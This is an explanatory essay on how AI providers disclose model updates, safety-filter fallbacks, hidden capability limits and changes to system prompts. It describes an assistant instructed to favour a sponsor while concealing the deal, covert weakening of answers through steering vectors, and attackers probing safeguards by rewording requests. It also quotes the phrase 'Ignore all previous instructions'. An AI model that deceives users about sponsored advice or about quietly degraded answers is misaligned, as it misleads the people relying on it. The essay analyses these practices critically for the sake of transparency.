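This method makes precise the FAA's idea that a cockpit should announce "operationally relevant" mode changes. It determines what people need to know and when, but not how to present it, as Heymann and Degani acknowledge. Presentation matters because pilots miss many codes even when the display is correct. Applying the method to AI also requires somebody to list the system's states and its users' tasks, which is feasible for a triage tool with three possible recommendations but not for everything people do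 with a chatbot. The method assumes that the same event in the same state always has the same result. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, so the classes would have to describe the kind of answer to expect rather than its exact words. Retraining usually changes a model slightly in thousands of places at once, which nobody could draw as a move from one state to another.

### Update opacity

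A doctor enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic tool and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical findings for another patient and gets a different diagnosis. This is an example of update opacity, the difficulty of explaining why two versions of a model disagree.

Hatherley argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) that the usual explanation tools don't show how an update has changed a model. For example, a tool that highlights the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis describes only the current model, so it doesn't show what the previous version would have highlighted.

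The doctor also can't simply trust the newer answer. Retraining can improve a model on average but make it worse for some patients, and Hatherley notes that even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Some of what she has learned from experience about when to rely on the tool and when to overrule it is now out of date. Hatherley cites 2019 experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates caused steep drops in the joint performance of people and their AI. Performance recovered as people relearned the system. Hatherley argues that recovery will take longer when users can't find out what changed. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

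Hatherley concedes that unexplained changes cause trouble whoever makes them, and gives the example of the shifting rules on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which left many doctors confused and distrustful. There are still three reasons to hold models to a higher standard than consultants, who rarely send out a notice when their advice changes. A colleague can ask a consultant why the advice changed, a model in use at hundreds of hospitals affects far more decisions, and people tend to defer to automated advice. The first reason seems the strongest, and it suggests that a notice should answer the question a doctor would have asked a colleague.

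One remedy is an "update card", a short document that lists changes in a model's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses after each update. Hatherley doubts that developers could keep producing these cards if they updated a system every other day. The cards would also add to a doctor's reading, and because they describe the model in general, they may not help her with a particular patient.

Developers can also try to make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the fraction of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 930, but fails on 45 of the original 900. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, and the compatibility score is 855 divided by 900, or 0.95. A doctor who had learned to trust the tool on those 45 cases would now be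 wrong to trust it. The score gives a missed stroke and a trivial slip the same weight, so it can show that an update will surprise people but not how much the surprise matters.

### A threshold for disclosure

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for updates that leave a system within its approved limits but change how far people should rely on it. Before release, the provider draws up a profile of the system, which lists the qualities that make up correct functioning, each with a method of measuring it. These qualities might include accuracy, robustness when the data change, cybersecurity, and how well human oversight works. The measurements at time *t* form a list of numbers, *m(t)*.

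A level function then sorts every possible list of measurements into a small number of levels:

*T(t) = L(m(t))*

Here *L* is the sorting rule and *T(t)* is the system's level at time *t*. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and there are three levels with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.92 stays at the top level, but at 0.89 it drops a level and the provider has to respond, for example by withdrawing the update or having the system assessed again. They prefer steps to a smooth scale, which would raise repeated alarms over small fluctuations near a boundary.

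The disclosure rule applies on the flat part of a step, where the level hasn't changed. Each time the provider releases an update, it calculates the distance between the current measurements and those at first deployment. If that distance exceeds a threshold, it must disclose the update:

*if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, then disclose*

In this formula, *t₀* is the time of deployment, *tᵢ* is the time of the update, Δ is the distance and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements. A provider can also give some qualities more weight than others, or give more weight to deteriorations than to improvements.

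In an example with invented numbers, a stroke tool keeps its top level if it scores at least 0.90 overall and at least 0.85 for patients over 75. The disclosure threshold is 0.05.

| Release | Overall accuracy | Accuracy over 75 | Distance from first release | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0 | – |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.02 | No |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.07 | Yes |
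| Fourth (the third withdrawn) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0 | No |

The third release has the best overall score, but the rule still requires disclosure because the tool has become less accurate for older patients. This is a strength of the rule, but it depends on the profile measuring older patients separately. If the profile had included only overall accuracy, the distance would have been 0.02 and the rule would not have required disclosure.

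The fourth release restores the original version, so the distance is zero and the rule requires no notice. This is a weakness in the rule, because doctors who read the notice about the third release have learned to be wary of the tool's advice on older patients, and that wariness is now out of date. New staff may never have used the original version. Measuring distance from the version users last heard about would catch the reversal. It would also catch slow drift across many small updates, which is the main advantage of measuring from a fixed starting point.

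Ferrario and Hatherley don't claim that any formula can select the qualities or the threshold. The provider has to justify its choices case by case and record them. If it decides that an update falls below the threshold and a patient is later harmed, investigators can examine that decision. When an update crosses the threshold, the hospital acknowledges the notice, which also creates a record that it arrived. Clinicians get a line or two at the point of use, managers get a summary, and auditors get the full file. However, the provider sets the threshold for its own duty to notify, and it has reasons to set it high.

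### Three triggers and three duties

Laws and codes of practice often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without giving criteria for recognising them. In a proposal that accompanies a scorecard of companies' disclosure practices, Abraham and Bucknall replace these words with three triggers, each of which creates a different duty.

A capability trigger applies when a change moves a system's benchmark results beyond a threshold, significantly alters what it refuses to do on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the system. Regulators may also reconsider which company counts as the system's legal provider.

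Under a drift trigger, a provider must update its documentation when a system's test results move beyond a calibrated threshold while the model's name stays the same, even if the system has become neither better nor worse. Testers send the same large set of prompts at intervals and compare the answers, for example by converting them into numbers that represent their meaning, or by counting how often the system returns data in the format a developer requested.

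A component trigger applies whenever someone changes any part of the system layer, from the system prompt to the routing between models. No test of behaviour is required. The provider must record the change in a public log within a fixed period.

An incident at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai shows why changes to a system's parts need their own trigger for notice. The hospital's software checks prescriptions against written rules. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how pharmacists revised the dosage rules for children aged 3 to 11 on 15 April 2024. Until then, the software had flagged the dose of one nasal spray two to four times a month. In May it did so 3,022 times. Nobody had retrained a model, and a log entry naming the spray and the age group would have explained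 the increase to any doctor who wondered about it.

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count. They acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to a fixed set of tests while the system's behaviour drifted elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Outsiders would also need permission to test, and most of the providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for people who test in good faith.

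The component trigger is the hardest to game because it doesn't depend on a measurement. For the same reason, it covers every typo fix in a system prompt. Those entries are tolerable in a log, where an auditor can search for what matters, but not on a user's screen. None of the three duties requires anyone to notify the person affected. Regulators, developers and researchers get better records, but somebody still has to decide which entries become notices.

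### What each extra alert costs

Hospital software records both the alerts it shows and what doctors do next, so its records are unusually good evidence of what happens when people get too many alerts. At one large teaching hospital, software produced 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for almost half. Many alerts were false alarms because the software checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the individual patient, such as heart measurements. Overriding an alert is therefore often the right decision, but doctors who get used to doing so may dismiss an important alert without reading it.

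In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

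For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points, acceptance was 10 percent lower. About a quarter of all reminders were such repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference to acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found that clinicians did not respond to them less as the months passed, contrary to the common belief that people get used to alerts. Six is a small sample, but the result suggests that notices don't have to lose their effect over time, and that a provider would do better to cut repeats than to keep redesigning the banner. The study compared clinicians and did not assign alerts at random. Clinicians with more reminders also tended to have patients with more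 illnesses, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for this.

Design seems to matter at least as much as number. The Shanghai software has three kinds of alert, and Tang and colleagues counted how often each stopped a prescription among the 123,914 that it flagged in 2024:

- A reminder only informed the doctor, and stopped 0.99 percent.
- A warning required the doctor either to revise the prescription or to give a reason for keeping it, and stopped 54.2 percent.
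- A mandatory alert blocked the prescription until the doctor revised it, and stopped 96.91 percent.

The last figure mostly reflects the design, since the doctor had no other way forward. The gap between the first two is more interesting, but the hospital assigned different problems to different kinds of alert, so the design can't explain all of it. The kind of problem made a large difference. Doctors gave up 68 percent of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2 percent of those flagged because the drug didn't match an approved use. A wrong dose is easy to correct, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug outside its approved uses usually does so deliberately.

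Sorting alerts by severity may help too. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same alert service. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them by severity, but only 34 percent at the hospital that didn't. The 100 percent rate suggests that those alerts left clinicians no choice, as in Shanghai. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, found that sorting alerts, requiring clinicians to give reasons, and using software that learns which alerts to suppress had each proved feasible in single-site studies.

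Most notices about AI systems resemble the Shanghai reminders, because they inform people without requiring a response. Someone who wants to know which medicines she can combine is more motivated to read a notice than a doctor facing the day's twentieth alert, so the 1 percent figure probably doesn't apply to AI notices. Still, for the few changes that could do serious harm, a provider could ask users to confirm, before continuing, that they have seen the notice.

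### When a notice is worth its cost

A short calculation can combine these considerations. All its numbers are invented except the 30 percent drop that Ancker and colleagues found for each additional reminder, and applying that figure to chatbot users is a guess.

An assistant has 1,000 users and already shows all of them one important warning. Ignoring it would cost 20 of them €200 each, so €4,000 is at stake. Half of all users heed notices, so the warning saves €2,000. The provider is considering a second notice, which would reduce the share of users who heed either notice by 30 percent, from 0.50 to 0.35. Reading the new notice would take each user time worth €0.10.

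The new notice is worth showing if

*n × 0.35 × h > 0.15 × W + 0.10 × N*

where *n* is the number of users for whom the change matters, *h* is what each of them loses by not knowing, *W* is the amount at stake in the existing warning, and *N* is the number of people who see the new notice. With all 1,000 users, the right-hand side comes to €600 for the weakened warning and €100 for reading time, or €700 in total.

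Suppose the assistant has temporarily become less accurate in Portuguese, and 30 users are about to ask it a question in Portuguese where a mistake would cost them €100 each. A notice saves 30 × 0.35 × €100, or €1,050, and costs €700, for a net gain of €350. Now suppose the provider has instead installed a faster model that answers equally well, and perhaps two users lose €20 each because they had timed other software to the old speed. The notice then saves 2 × 0.35 × €20, or €14, and still costs €700, for a net loss of €686.

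The provider can do much better by choosing who sees the notice. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 users write in Portuguese, that they include the 30 at risk, and that they account for a tenth of the €4,000 at stake in the existing warning. Showing the notice only to them still saves €1,050, but it costs just €60 in weakened warnings and €10 in reading time. The net gain rises from €350 to €980 because the other 900 users, who had no use for the notice, no longer see it.

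The calculation is much less helpful for a change of objective. Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to favour a sponsor's products, and 300 customers each overpay by €8 as a result. A notice to everyone would save €840, a net gain of €140. If they overpay by €6, it would save €630, and the shop could conclude that its customers are €70 better off not knowing. A €2 difference in the estimated overpayment changes the result, and the shop making the estimate is being paid by the sponsor. Another reason to tell customers, whatever the calculation shows, is that they are taking advice and would weigh it differently if they knew that someone had paid for it.

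### Three changes under four tests

The examples in the calculation are also useful for comparing the tests.

| Test | Faster but equivalent model | New instruction to favour a sponsor | Temporary loss of accuracy in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| State diagrams | No notice | Notice to customers | Notice to users of that language, at the start and at the end |
| Distance threshold | No disclosure | Disclosure only if the profile measures impartiality | Disclosure only if the profile measures that language separately and the provider measures between updates |
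| Three triggers | Log entry if the speed comes from new routing or less computation | Log entry | Updated documentation if the test prompts include that language |
| Expected value | Not worth a notice | Depends on a guess | Worth a notice, above all to users of that language |

The tests give nearly the same answer for the faster model, provided it really is equivalent. A provider usually knows only that it scored the same as the old model on the provider's own evaluations. Two models with the same accuracy can fail on different questions, so a compatibility score would be worth checking before anyone decides not to tell people about the change.

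They differ most on the sponsor case. The instruction needn't make the assistant any less capable, so a profile of ordinary performance measures would show a distance close to zero. The state diagrams detect the change, because a customer who wants the best kettle for the money needs to tell an impartial recommendation from a paid one, but only if someone thought to include that task. The component trigger doesn't depend on that foresight, since the shop has edited a system prompt, but it would produce a log entry that customers are unlikely to read. It might not produce even that, because Abraham and Bucknall designed their proposal mainly for providers that run their own systems, and here the operator wrote the instruction. Rules about changes of objective should therefore treat an instruction that sets the system's aims against those of the person taking its advice as material as soon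 as it is written, without requiring a measurement first.

The loss of accuracy in Portuguese is hard to notice in time. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule compares measurements when the provider releases an update, but a fault can begin between updates. If few users write in Portuguese, an average over all languages would hardly change. The drift trigger might detect the fault, but it then requires updating the documentation, which could happen after engineers have fixed the problem. The state diagrams and the calculation both support showing people who write in Portuguese a message in that language for as long as the fault lasts, and another when it ends.

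## Telling users when a safety filter switches the model that answers

In a safety fallback, the provider's own software sends the question to another model and records which one answered. The provider therefore knows about the switch from the start, whereas a fault that makes an assistant worse in Portuguese can begin without anyone there noticing. The provider already has the facts for a notice and only has to decide whether to share them. In three cases between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic changed some people's answers without notifying them.

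### From a flagged question to an answer

Suppose a pharmacology student is using Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic's most capable public line. She attaches a paper on snake venom and asks how chemists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The research behind captopril began with venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this research to show how hard it can be to tell medical research from dangerous research.

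Classifiers check both her question and the paper for offensive hacking, biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model's abilities by extracting its reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in building the most advanced language models. Most questions pass, but if hers does not, the app sends it to a weaker model. In late 2026 that was Opus 5 for biology and the older Opus 4.8 for hacking, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

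The student then gets the usual notice and label, and the model menu changes to Opus 5. The menu is more useful here than a cockpit selector switch because it shows the model in use rather than the one she picked.

She can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged question then pauses the conversation, and she chooses whether to edit the question or send it to a weaker model. Like the Shanghai hospital's warnings, the pause requires a response before she can continue, so she can hardly miss it. But automatic switching is on by default, and someone who has never heard of fallbacks has no reason to look for the setting.

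The topics that trigger a fallback depend on the model and can change over time. Opus 5 does not fall back for biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research projects that worry the company most. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it does fall back to Opus 5 for these questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier in August. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Someone asking what a lab result means should now rarely trigger a fallback, though toxicology questions like the student's still can.

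### What programmers and automated agents receive

Fallback is off on the API until a programmer sets it up. Without it, a flagged question returns an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "bio" or "cyber". Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that this response carries the web's standard code for success. Software that checks only for error codes will count it as a normal exchange, while the customer sees a blank space.

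If the programmer turns fallback on, the response contains the weaker model's name and answer. A marker inside the answer records which model declined, which took over, and the category that caused the switch. A separate usage record lists every attempt.

At the launch of Fable 5, programmers got less information about a switch. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described a marker that named the two models but gave no reason for the switch. Many apps stream answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. If a classifier blocked a streamed answer before its first word, the weaker model answered instead, with no marker in the stream. Bricken and colleagues called this retry "invisible", although the usage record at the end still showed it. According to the current guide, a marker now appears at the start.

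A switch is even harder to notice when the user relies on an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps and often delegates parts of it to other agents. Suppose the student asks an agent to summarise 40 papers, and it gives ten to each of four helpers. A paper on venom triggers the classifier for one helper. If fallback is set up for that helper, it continues on Opus while the other three stay on Fable. If the programmer set up fallback only for the main agent, the helper gets no answer, because the setting does not carry over. In either case the student receives a single report. Unless the software passes the marker along at every step, she can't tell that a weaker model wrote a quarter of it, or that the summary of one paper is missing.

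| Recipient | What arrives after a flag | How the switch can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | A weaker model's answer, a notice and a label | She skips the notice, or copies the answer without it |
| Programmer, default settings | An empty answer with a stop reason | The software counts it as a success |
| Programmer with fallback on | A weaker model's answer, its name, and a marker with the reason | The software never reads the marker |
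| Agent with several helpers | A switch or a refusal for the flagged helper only | The combined report leaves it out |

### Rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex

When OpenAI began routing emotional messages to a stricter model in September 2025, users learned of a switch mainly by asking. Turley said ChatGPT would answer truthfully, but users had to suspect a switch before asking. "Which model are you?" was also a new message for the router, so unless the software kept track, a truthful reply could name a different model from the one that had answered the previous message.

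OpenAI had a reason to be careful about wording. If someone who has just described a breakdown sees a banner saying that a filter has flagged her message, she could feel rebuked and stop talking. But a small label with the model's name would have avoided most of that risk. It would also have given her another explanation for a sudden change of tone, which she might otherwise blame on what she had said.

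In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described as its most capable yet at cybersecurity. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted". A developer reading that phrase would not expect answers from an older model.

In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a thread on Hacker News, a user posted a log from 12 February showing a December snapshot of GPT-5.2 as the answering model. The correct name had therefore reached the user's computer, and OpenAI only had to display it. OpenAI began switching models before it had built a notice. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a user quoted the company as saying that it planned to add notices to all its Codex products, with a link to an identity check that would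 restore access. The same user quoted a different policy for programmers using the API. They could temporarily lose access if suspicious traffic passed a threshold, and their requests would return an error code naming the cybersecurity policy, so they would at least know that something had happened.

One Hacker News user was rerouted again even after passing the identity check, and noticed quickly because the difference was "apparent". A few months later, though, a Claude user asked Fable 5 to correct the mathematics in a machine-learning paper and got Opus 4.8 instead. The user wrote that the work was good and that only the notice revealed the switch. These are two anecdotes about different models and tasks, but they are reason enough not to rely on users to detect a switch from the quality of the answers.

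### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of new safeguard, which many people later confused. In its launch post, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5 when requests involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. It promised to tell users every time, and estimated that these fallbacks would occur in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

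The launch post did not mention the other safeguard, which limited Fable's help with "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models on many computers at once. Anthropic described it only in section 1.5 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety testing. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage in full. "[T]hese safeguards will not be visible to the user," Anthropic wrote, and Fable would not hand the request to another model. It would go on answering, less effectively, and Anthropic named three ways of bringing this about:

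- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations, to push it towards or away from some behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, so that a model behaves differently without full retraining.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It gave no figure for how much weaker the answers would be.

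Researchers found the passage within hours and objected loudly. The next day Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported the company's apology and quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did.

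Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still briefly describes the original safeguard in a section on the model's welfare. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic tracked as possible signs of distress. It found no increase in these failures in the version it released, but the prototypes suggest that it is difficult to weaken a model in only one narrow area.

Under the hidden limit, Fable 5 was still writing the answers, but Anthropic had put it in a restricted mode. Some reports instead described the limit as a secret switch of models. For example, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that the program would default to a less capable model. The difference matters for disclosure because a label naming the model would have been accurate but would not have told users about the restriction, which is what they needed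 to know.

The protests also mixed two complaints, that Anthropic was withholding help with AI research and that it was hiding when it did so. The reversal addressed only the secrecy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### The argument for keeping a safeguard secret

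Along with its apology, Anthropic posted its argument for hiding the safeguard, which Willison reproduces. Anyone can test a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier needs a wide safety margin, so it also catches many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker no such feedback, so the company can draw the boundary closer to the requests it is worried about and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms.

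Anthropic's decision to make the safeguard visible involved a trade-off. Its spokesperson warned at the time that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. A researcher with a harmless project could fairly say that the reversal made her more likely to lose access to Fable's full abilities.

But Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards for hacking and biology, where it feared catastrophic misuse. The essay on silent safeguards asks why the company did not use secrecy there if it is so much more secure. According to Anthropic's launch post, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. A company can therefore build a fairly strong visible safeguard if it accepts more false alarms or takes longer over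 the work. Secrecy saved Anthropic time and reduced false alarms. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert rejected that justification outright, arguing that a company that can't meet its safety targets should not release the model.

The figure of 0.03 percent also understates how many people the secrecy affected. At that rate, the hidden limit weakens 300 of every million requests. Suppose 20,000 of the million concern machine learning. The people who sent those 20,000 can't tell which 300 Anthropic weakened, so they all have to allow for the possibility that theirs were among them. If a visible classifier were ten times as broad, it would send 3,000 requests to Opus, but the people who sent the other 17,000 would know that they got Fable at full strength. The 20,000 and the factor of ten are invented, but the point holds whenever far more people have reason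 to worry than the safeguard affects.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct, because users can't report a block they don't know about. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says these reports help it narrow the classifiers. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company when it retrained its biology classifier, but user reports are the only source that doesn't depend on the company looking for its own errors. Without them, outsiders can't check whether a hidden limit is growing.

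Fallbacks also make a model harder to test, even when they are visible, as Fable's are. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how evaluators handled them. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for Fable on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked, and 55.56 percent when every block counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. On a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus, though those tasks may also have been harder.

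These evaluators could separate the two models' work because Anthropic recorded each switch, though some had to search the logs to find the records. With the hidden limit, they would have had a single score that they couldn't break down. An evaluator trying to measure how much Fable could speed up AI development, the ability that worried Anthropic, would have tested the weakened version unless the company supplied an unrestricted one.

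Weakened answers also harm the people who act on them. A researcher with a new way of making training more stable might ask Fable to find the bug in her code, get a plausible fix that doesn't work, and conclude after a few weeks that the idea was wrong, without ever learning why it failed. If Fable had refused, she would have lost only an afternoon, because she would have asked another model or a colleague. This harm falls mostly on people who trust the tool. A rival laboratory can compare Fable's answers with those of several other models, and one commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours. Another doubted it, since someone who has never seen Fable at full strength has nothing to compare it with. Neither offered evidence, but if the first commenter is right, the secrecy would mostly have deceived people Anthropic wasn't trying to stop.

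The technique could also spread to other subjects. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Software around the model overrode that aim without changing the model's training. In the same way, a company could make an honest model less honest on one sensitive topic, or make an impartial one favour a government, and do so only for members of one political party. Governments might press companies to do this. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that employees who discover one can cite a clear promise when they report it. It also wants companies to publish "system specs", which would extend the standards they now set for the model to the whole deployed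 system.

Anthropic's argument would be stronger if a hidden limit affected only people who were breaking the rules, but nobody outside the company could measure how often that was the case. That seems reason enough to reject secrecy about whether an answer has been weakened in a product people use to make decisions, even when the reason for weakening it is good.

### Keeping the trigger secret but not the switch

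A bank that declines a card payment tells the customer, but doesn't publish its fraud rules. AI companies can likewise tell users that a safeguard has acted without revealing what triggers it. The student with the venom paper needs to know that Opus wrote her answer and that biology was the reason, but not the classifier's rules or the score her question received.

Attackers can still learn from such a notice whether an attempt got through. But the company can make probing expensive instead of hiding the results. Anthropic counts refused requests against a customer's usage limits. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those for biology and AI development, specifically to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose categories with few measured false positives, because otherwise innocent customers would often pay for its mistakes.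 For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, it also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Honest users give up some money or privacy under each of these measures, but they can see what they give up and decide whether to accept it.

The cases differ in what the companies made public in general, and in what they told a person about a particular answer:

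| System and date | General practice | Particular answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Described in Turley's statement | Model named if the user asked | Sensitive or emotional content, in general terms |
| Codex, February 2026 | Monitoring announced | No notice yet | None on screen |
| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Described in the system card | Nothing | None |
| Claude apps, late 2026 | Described on help pages | Notice and label | Help pages list the topics |
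| Claude API, late 2026 | Described in the developer guide | Refusal, or the name of the model that answered | A category, which can be blank |

By late 2026, Anthropic's stated policy was to show users of its own apps every switch to a fallback model. OpenAI had said only that ChatGPT would answer users who asked about a switch and that the company planned to add notices to Codex. The Codex plan was better than the ChatGPT approach because a notice that links to the identity check gives a security researcher a way to respond to the switch.

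### Where notices still fail

A notice that the model has changed can arrive after the customer's software has recorded which model is answering. Suppose a classifier stops Fable halfway through streaming an answer, and Opus continues from the text so far. The start of the stream has already identified Fable as the author. The marker where Opus takes over and the record at the end both identify Opus, but software that reads the model's name only at the start will attribute the whole answer to Fable. If the programmer has turned streaming off, Opus starts again without seeing Fable's partial answer, so the customer gets an answer from one model, which is easier to label correctly.

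Later messages can lack the marker. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, so the customer doesn't pay for another likely refusal. Those answers carry no marker because no model declined the requests. A program that counts markers could report one fallback in a conversation where Opus wrote the last 20 answers. Bricken and colleagues and the current guide therefore tell programmers to check the usage record. That works, but it depends on thousands of companies reading the guide, and their customers can't tell which ones have.

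Automated work makes this worse because nobody is watching when the notice appears. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches in a separate log event rather than in the text of the answer. A developer who returns to a finished program sees only the program, and if the work passes to a colleague, the log may not go with it. The simplest remedy is to record the switch in the finished work, for instance with a note at the top of the student's report that Opus 5 summarised papers 11 to 20.

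Some notices give no useful reason. In the API, the category is blank when a refusal fits none of the named areas, and Anthropic tells programmers to treat the blank as normal. Another category, "general_harms", covers every other part of its usage policy. On its help pages, Anthropic promises chat users a label and a notice that the model has switched, but does not say that the notice will name the topic. Programmers may therefore learn more about a switch than the person who asked the question. Even if the notice names the correct topic, a student who sees "biology" can't tell whether to rephrase her question or remove the paper she attached. Naming the item that triggered the check would let her fix the problem. It would also help someone trying to hide a dangerous request in a file, so a provider might reasonably offer this only to users whose identity it has verified.

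Finally, a fallback can outlast its cause. The student's question about captopril takes one message, but an hour later the menu is still on Opus 5. When she asks for help with statistics, which Fable would have answered, she gets the weaker model. The menu and the label both show Opus 5, but she has stopped looking at them, much as pilots stop looking at mode codes. Switching back by hand may not work, because the venom paper is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before they retry. A better design would offer to return her to Fable when she changes the subject, and would warn her then that the old file might trigger another switch.

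## Publishing the instructions an AI system is given, and changes to them

A label that names the model shows when Opus has replaced Fable, but it doesn't change when a company rewrites its chatbot's instructions. Customers can find out about a rewrite only by seeing the instructions or hearing about them from someone who has seen them, and most AI companies keep their instructions private.

### How instructions reach a model

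A chatbot's instructions come from several parties, who may want different things. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks them by authority:

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them.
- System rules come from OpenAI too, but it can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from the business that builds on OpenAI's API.
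- User instructions are whatever the person types.
- Guidelines, such as avoiding swearing, give way as soon as the context calls for something else.

Text from web pages, files and tools has no authority by default. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one, or the later one if they rank equally. If a business sets up a maths tutor that gives only hints, a pupil who types "Ignore all previous instructions" should still get only hints. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote much of the Model Spec in October 2026 but left the ranking essentially unchanged.

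OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, so those rules are partly in the weights. The system and developer instructions, together usually called the system prompt, are text supplied with each conversation. Anyone with access to the prompt can change it in a minute, while retraining a model takes much more work.

Suppose a kitchenware shop gives its assistant this prompt:

> You are the shopping assistant for Hearthside. Find the product that best suits the customer's needs and budget. Take prices and delivery times from the catalogue. Keep answers short.

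A customer asks for a quiet kettle under €40, and the assistant recommends one for €24. The shop then signs a deal with a manufacturer called Brightwell and adds a sentence:

> If a Brightwell product meets the customer's request, recommend it first, and do not mention our agreement with Brightwell.

The next customer asks the same question and gets a Brightwell kettle for €32. It is quiet and under €40, and everything the assistant wrote about it is true. But the assistant now looks for a Brightwell kettle that is good enough, instead of the best kettle for the customer as it did before. Typing "ignore any sponsors" shouldn't help her, because the shop's instruction takes priority over hers.

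A customer who is advised to buy a Brightwell kettle can't tell from that answer whether the prompt was changed to favor the brand, since the kettle might have been the best choice anyway. A tester could run 100 different requests with both versions of the prompt and find, say, that Brightwell's share of the recommendations rose from 20 percent to 80 percent. That comparison requires both prompts, and the customer has only one answer from one version.

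### Grok's instructions in 2025

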